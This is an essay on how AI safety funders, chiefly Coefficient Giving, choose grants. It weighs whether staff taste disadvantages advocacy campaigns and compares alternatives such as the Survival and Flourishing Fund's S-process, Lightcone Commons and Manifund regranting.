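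Technical research offers a rough test of this. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that his field had too few grantmakers, but also that searches for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for money. Open Philanthropy then hired more people and prepared an open call for applications. Coefficient Giving says its commitments to technical safety, security and training people for the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026. Faster AI progress and bigger grants to existing groups explain some of the increase. Still, a field that seemed to have few good projects is on course to receive about six times as much money in 2026 as in 2024, and the same might happen with campaigning if Coefficient asked for proposals.

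Critics have misjudged the funder too. Habryka, who runs the rationalist nonprofit Lightcone, once listed many people and organizations he believed Open Philanthropy would no longer support. He guessed, with considerable doubt, that Redwood Research was among them. Coefficient has funded Redwood since then, and in 2026 its staff recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years.

Muehlhauser warns against this kind of guessing. He says his organization declines the vast majority of proposals, and that people can't tell the reason from a refusal. The team may be busy with something else that quarter, or another funder may suit the project better. Coefficient still says that staff time is the main limit on its work and that it will keep turning down good proposals.

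This is a fair defense against accusations of bias, but other donors still treat a refusal as a bad sign. When CAIP asked individuals for help, one forum reader was wary because every major funder had passed, and the reader thought they probably knew something they wouldn't say in public. Open Philanthropy's refusal therefore also made it harder for CAIP to raise money from others.

Muehlhauser also says that staff often disagree about which grants are good enough and don't settle it by majority vote. Cari Tuna similarly says, in an interview in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, that Coefficient hires grantmakers with deep expertise and trusts their judgment. Disagreement adds variety only if staff in the minority can act on their views. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from one person besides the investigator. If three in ten grantmakers would back a street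 campaign, two chosen at random would both back it only 9% of the time. The real odds are probably better, since a grantmaker who likes campaigns can look for ones to fund.

### Grantees who plan around the funder

Lewars, the donor adviser who would like to see two Coefficients, says he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. A single program officer's decision can determine whether some of these organizations survive. Habryka goes further in a comment he labels partly speculative. He thinks Open Philanthropy never tells grantees to avoid controversy, but that those who don't take the hint get less money.

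Grantees might plan this way even if Habryka is wrong about the funder. A policy institute invited to sign a letter alongside PauseAI can't easily find out whether Coefficient would mind, and it sees no downside to declining. So a funder with no objection to outsider tactics could still end up with grantees who avoid them.

Muehlhauser says that he has funded hundreds of people who disagree with him in major ways, and that grantees criticize AI companies too rarely. A colleague of his collected examples of staff and grantees who had criticized them. Some turned out to be from Future Perfect, a section of Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected the list. But criticizing OpenAI is a safer way to disagree with Coefficient than adopting a tactic that its staff dislike.

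Longer grants would help, because an organization with three years of money can take a risk in the first year and show results before it has to ask for more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recently got a recommendation for $68 million over three years.

### Telling taste from judgment

Coefficient could test whether its staff's backgrounds affect its decisions. It could take thirty old applications, remove the names, and ask two people from research and two from campaigning to score them separately against the published criteria. If the two groups scored advocacy proposals differently but research proposals similarly, then backgrounds probably do affect the decisions.

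One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that fixed criteria would invite abuse, because groups paid by the meeting would arrange hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe would add points for the quality of the meetings and let staff overrule the total if they explained why. These changes answer most of the objection. A scoring sheet can also build in the funder's taste, which it is meant to remove, for instance by giving half of the points for published reports.

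Averaging managers' scores can also exclude proposals that some of them strongly favor. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers have scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded it if the average passed a threshold, which rose over time to 2.9. At that threshold, the fund would approve a proposal that four managers each scored 3, but reject one that two scored 5 and two scored −1, because its average would be 2. Campaigns divide people more than research papers do, so a rule like this probably works against campaigns even when every manager scores honestly.

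Forecasts would be a stronger test. Longview says it attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided the estimates were too hard to get right. Smaller outcomes, such as whether a bill gets a hearing or how many cosponsors it attracts, are easier to predict.

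Suppose staff gave each of 20 campaigns a 20% chance of reaching some milestone, and 10 reached it. If the forecasts were right and the campaigns independent, 10 or more would reach it about 0.3% of the time. Coefficient would have to conclude that its staff underrated campaigners, unless one event had helped them all, as the Hugging Face breach did in 2026. Staff would have to write forecasts for rejected proposals as well as funded ones.

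It is harder to learn what the rejected projects would have achieved. Some find other backers, but those projects may not be typical of the rest, since they impressed another funder. Coefficient could pick 40 borderline applications, fund 20 of them by lottery at $200,000 each, and compare the two groups a few years later. This would cost $4 million, about 0.4% of what it may give to AI safety in 2026. Tuna's experience with lead poisoning suggests that funders should also review cases where they didn't act. Her organization identified the problem in 2019 but waited for more data, and she now regrets the delay.

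### Choosing the outsiders

A funder that diversifies still relies on its staff's taste, because the same staff choose the outsiders. The staff may choose tame ones, as climate foundations did after 2010, when most of their money for mobilizing the public went to established national organizations.

Funding an outsider group can be worse than funding none if the group has no influence beyond what officials already grant to insiders. In the square-root example, the 31 that such a group gets adds nothing, so the average return is 5.0, compared with 6.0 from backing insiders alone.

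Coefficient Giving's call for founders, Project Tailwind, shows how a funder's process can narrow the choice of tactics. *Build something important* lists ideas for new organizations, each endorsed by a grantmaker who wants to fund it. Founders may also propose their own ideas, and *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a funding range of $200,000 to more than $200 million. The skills it names include machine learning research, auditing, building hardware, founding organizations and communicating with the public. It doesn't mention organizing volunteers or running a political campaign. Coefficient also pays a bounty for successful referrals and uses talent scouts, according to *About Project Tailwind*. Both methods are likely to find people the existing network already knows.

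A campaigner could still apply and might get a large grant, but Tuna's examples of the AI safety work that Coefficient supports are journalism, think tanks and training, not campaigns. ARI's advertisements also show that a group can accept the funder's money and still be awkward for people in Washington. Coefficient's staff may pass over the more aggressive groups because they judge that supporting them could do real harm to other grantees. Their choices can't show whether that is the reason, so some people have designed schemes that let others choose.

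### The S-process

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a procedure called the S-process. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes its main parts. It works roughly like this:

1. Groups apply, and the fund gathers a panel of people called recommenders.
2. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. She sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value falls in between.
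3. Each funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much the funder wants to hand the next dollar to that person.
4. A computer simulates spending the money a little at a time. Each slice goes to the recommender whom the funder currently values most, and she passes it to the applicant she values most, given what others have already provided.
5. Everyone discusses the results and adjusts the curves. The funders then make the final decisions and can add grants of their own.

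Suppose a funder has $3 million and trusts three recommenders equally, so each directs $1 million. Two of them see value only in a policy institute. The third values the first dollar to a campaign at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $2 million, and she values every dollar to the institute at 4. Even the last dollar of her million is worth 5 to her in the campaign, so she gives it the whole amount, whereas a majority vote would have given the campaign nothing.

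The process also takes account of other people's money. If somebody else had already given the campaign $800,000, she would add only $400,000 and give the remaining $600,000 to the institute, because once the campaign has $1.2 million she values another dollar for it no more than a dollar for the institute. One weakness is that a recommender may hold back from a group because she expects others to support it, and the others may hold back for the same reason.

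According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the S-process favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that please everybody. This suits unpopular tactics but exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse. The fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement* describes a safeguard used in an early round, in which participants shared information and had some power to veto grants. Vetoes prevent harm, but they could also let one cautious person block a protest group that everyone else liked.

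The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had organized about $152 million in gifts and grants by the end of 2025, according to a copy of its home page, with the yearly total rising from $2 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2025. It supported CAIP more than once. Not every outsider has done well, and PauseAI US opened a fundraising appeal on Manifund with "SFF main round did us dirty!" Recommenders can also lack relevant knowledge. One told CAIP that he or she was not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people there, so the panel may have relied on much the same opinions as Open Philanthropy did.

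Outside its main rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives some individuals, called speculators, their own budgets for quick grants. The fund can increase these budgets through adjustments it calls "impact futures", which tie a speculator's future spending to past choices. Few other AI safety funders attempt this. Nobody seems to have measured whether the fund's grants achieve more per dollar than Coefficient's.

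### Lightcone Commons and Manifund

Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new fund, uses the same S-process with less paperwork and four rounds a year. It expected to distribute about $20 million in 2026 and planned to publish its first recommendations on 23 October, so it is too early to tell what its grants achieve. Moskovitz is one of its first donors, although Habryka had complained that Lightcone couldn't get Open Philanthropy's money. He and the other donors don't choose the grants themselves, but a funder in an S-process still chooses whose judgment to trust. A funder who distrusted campaigners could draw a low curve for every recommender who favoured them.

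Manifund spreads decisions further, since each of its regrantors decides alone. In 2025 it made 234 grants averaging about $26,000, while Coefficient made 226 AI safety grants averaging about $1.8 million. Projects seeking money from Manifund have included corporate campaigns against AI companies, which many foundations would avoid.

Grants of this size can start a group or keep one alive. Building PauseAI, for example, cost less than 24 average Manifund grants combined. But such grants can't pay for a national campaign that achieves little until it reaches a large scale.

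### Three ways to hand over more of the decision

Coefficient already recommends grants to other donors. Applicants to Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals could receive money from Good Ventures or from more than 20 other philanthropists. Muehlhauser said that his organization had helped move tens of millions of dollars from such donors in a year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. These donors exercise judgment, since they reject most of the recommendations. But they mostly choose from what Coefficient shows them, so they are unlikely to consider a group that its staff overlooked.

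Lewars quotes Coefficient as saying that the AI grants it suggests to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. If that is right and returns follow a square-root curve, the neglected work has between a twenty-fifth and a quarter of the money it would need for its marginal grants to be only as cost-effective as Good Ventures'. These are Coefficient's own estimates, and it has a reason to make such grants sound attractive to donors. Even so, it is striking that Coefficient acknowledges its main donor's limits may sacrifice this much impact.

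A second approach is to pay for another large funder. Giving a new organization $100 million a year for five years would cost $500 million, about half of what Coefficient expects to give AI safety in 2026. Lewars concedes that new funders would probably make worse grants at first, compete for the same few grantmakers and sometimes fund the same work twice. He also doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, although Coefficient's technical AI grants are on course to nearly triple.

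The new funder would need its money in advance, because if Coefficient had to renew the grant every year, the new staff would soon be asking what Coefficient thought of their ideas. It would also need to hire from outside Coefficient. Otherwise, the new foundation might make the same choices as Coefficient, despite costing half a billion dollars. Green-Lowe suggests hiring experienced political staff and grantmakers from traditional foundations, and in mid-2025 he thought both were easy to find.

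Coefficient could instead reserve part of its budget for tactics its staff doubt and let someone else control that money. It has done something similar with timing. Claire Zabel runs a team that plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while other teams cover a wider range of dates. A 5% reserve would be about $50 million a year, more than 80 times what it cost to build PauseAI. This scheme is the quickest to set up and the easiest to cancel. A director who disliked the first controversial grant could end the reserve immediately, unless the board had fixed its budget for several years.

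### Spillovers and names

The schemes differ in whose money pays for a controversial campaign, and so in what an official or a hostile reporter would find.

| Scheme | Who picks the grants | Whose money | Results so far | Coefficient's name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-process | Recommenders, weighted by funders | Mostly Tallinn's | $152 million organized, 2019–2025 | Absent |
| Lightcone Commons | Recommenders, weighted by funders | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | First round only | Linked through Moskovitz |
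| Manifund regrantors | Individuals | Various donors | 234 grants in 2025 | Attached only if it pays |
| Recommending grants | Other donors, from Coefficient's suggestions | Other donors' | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Off the grant, but linked by the advice |
| Second large funder | New staff | Coefficient's, at first | None at that scale | Attached until other donors join |
| Reserved budget | A separate panel or team | Coefficient's | Untried for tactics | Fully attached |

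Coefficient can keep its name off a campaign only if someone else funds it. Any fund it pays for will list it as a donor, or should, because hiding the link would be riskier than admitting it. The trouble over the Horizon fellowships came from money that looked secret. If its grant is public, Coefficient could at least tell officials truthfully that it gave the money in advance and has no say in how the fund spends it. Some people will accept that, but others, like The Stanford Review's writers, may see one network of donors and not care which of them gave the money.

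Changing who pays doesn't prevent damage caused by the protest itself. Only a veto over grants, like the one in the early S-process, could do that, and only when the protesters need the money.
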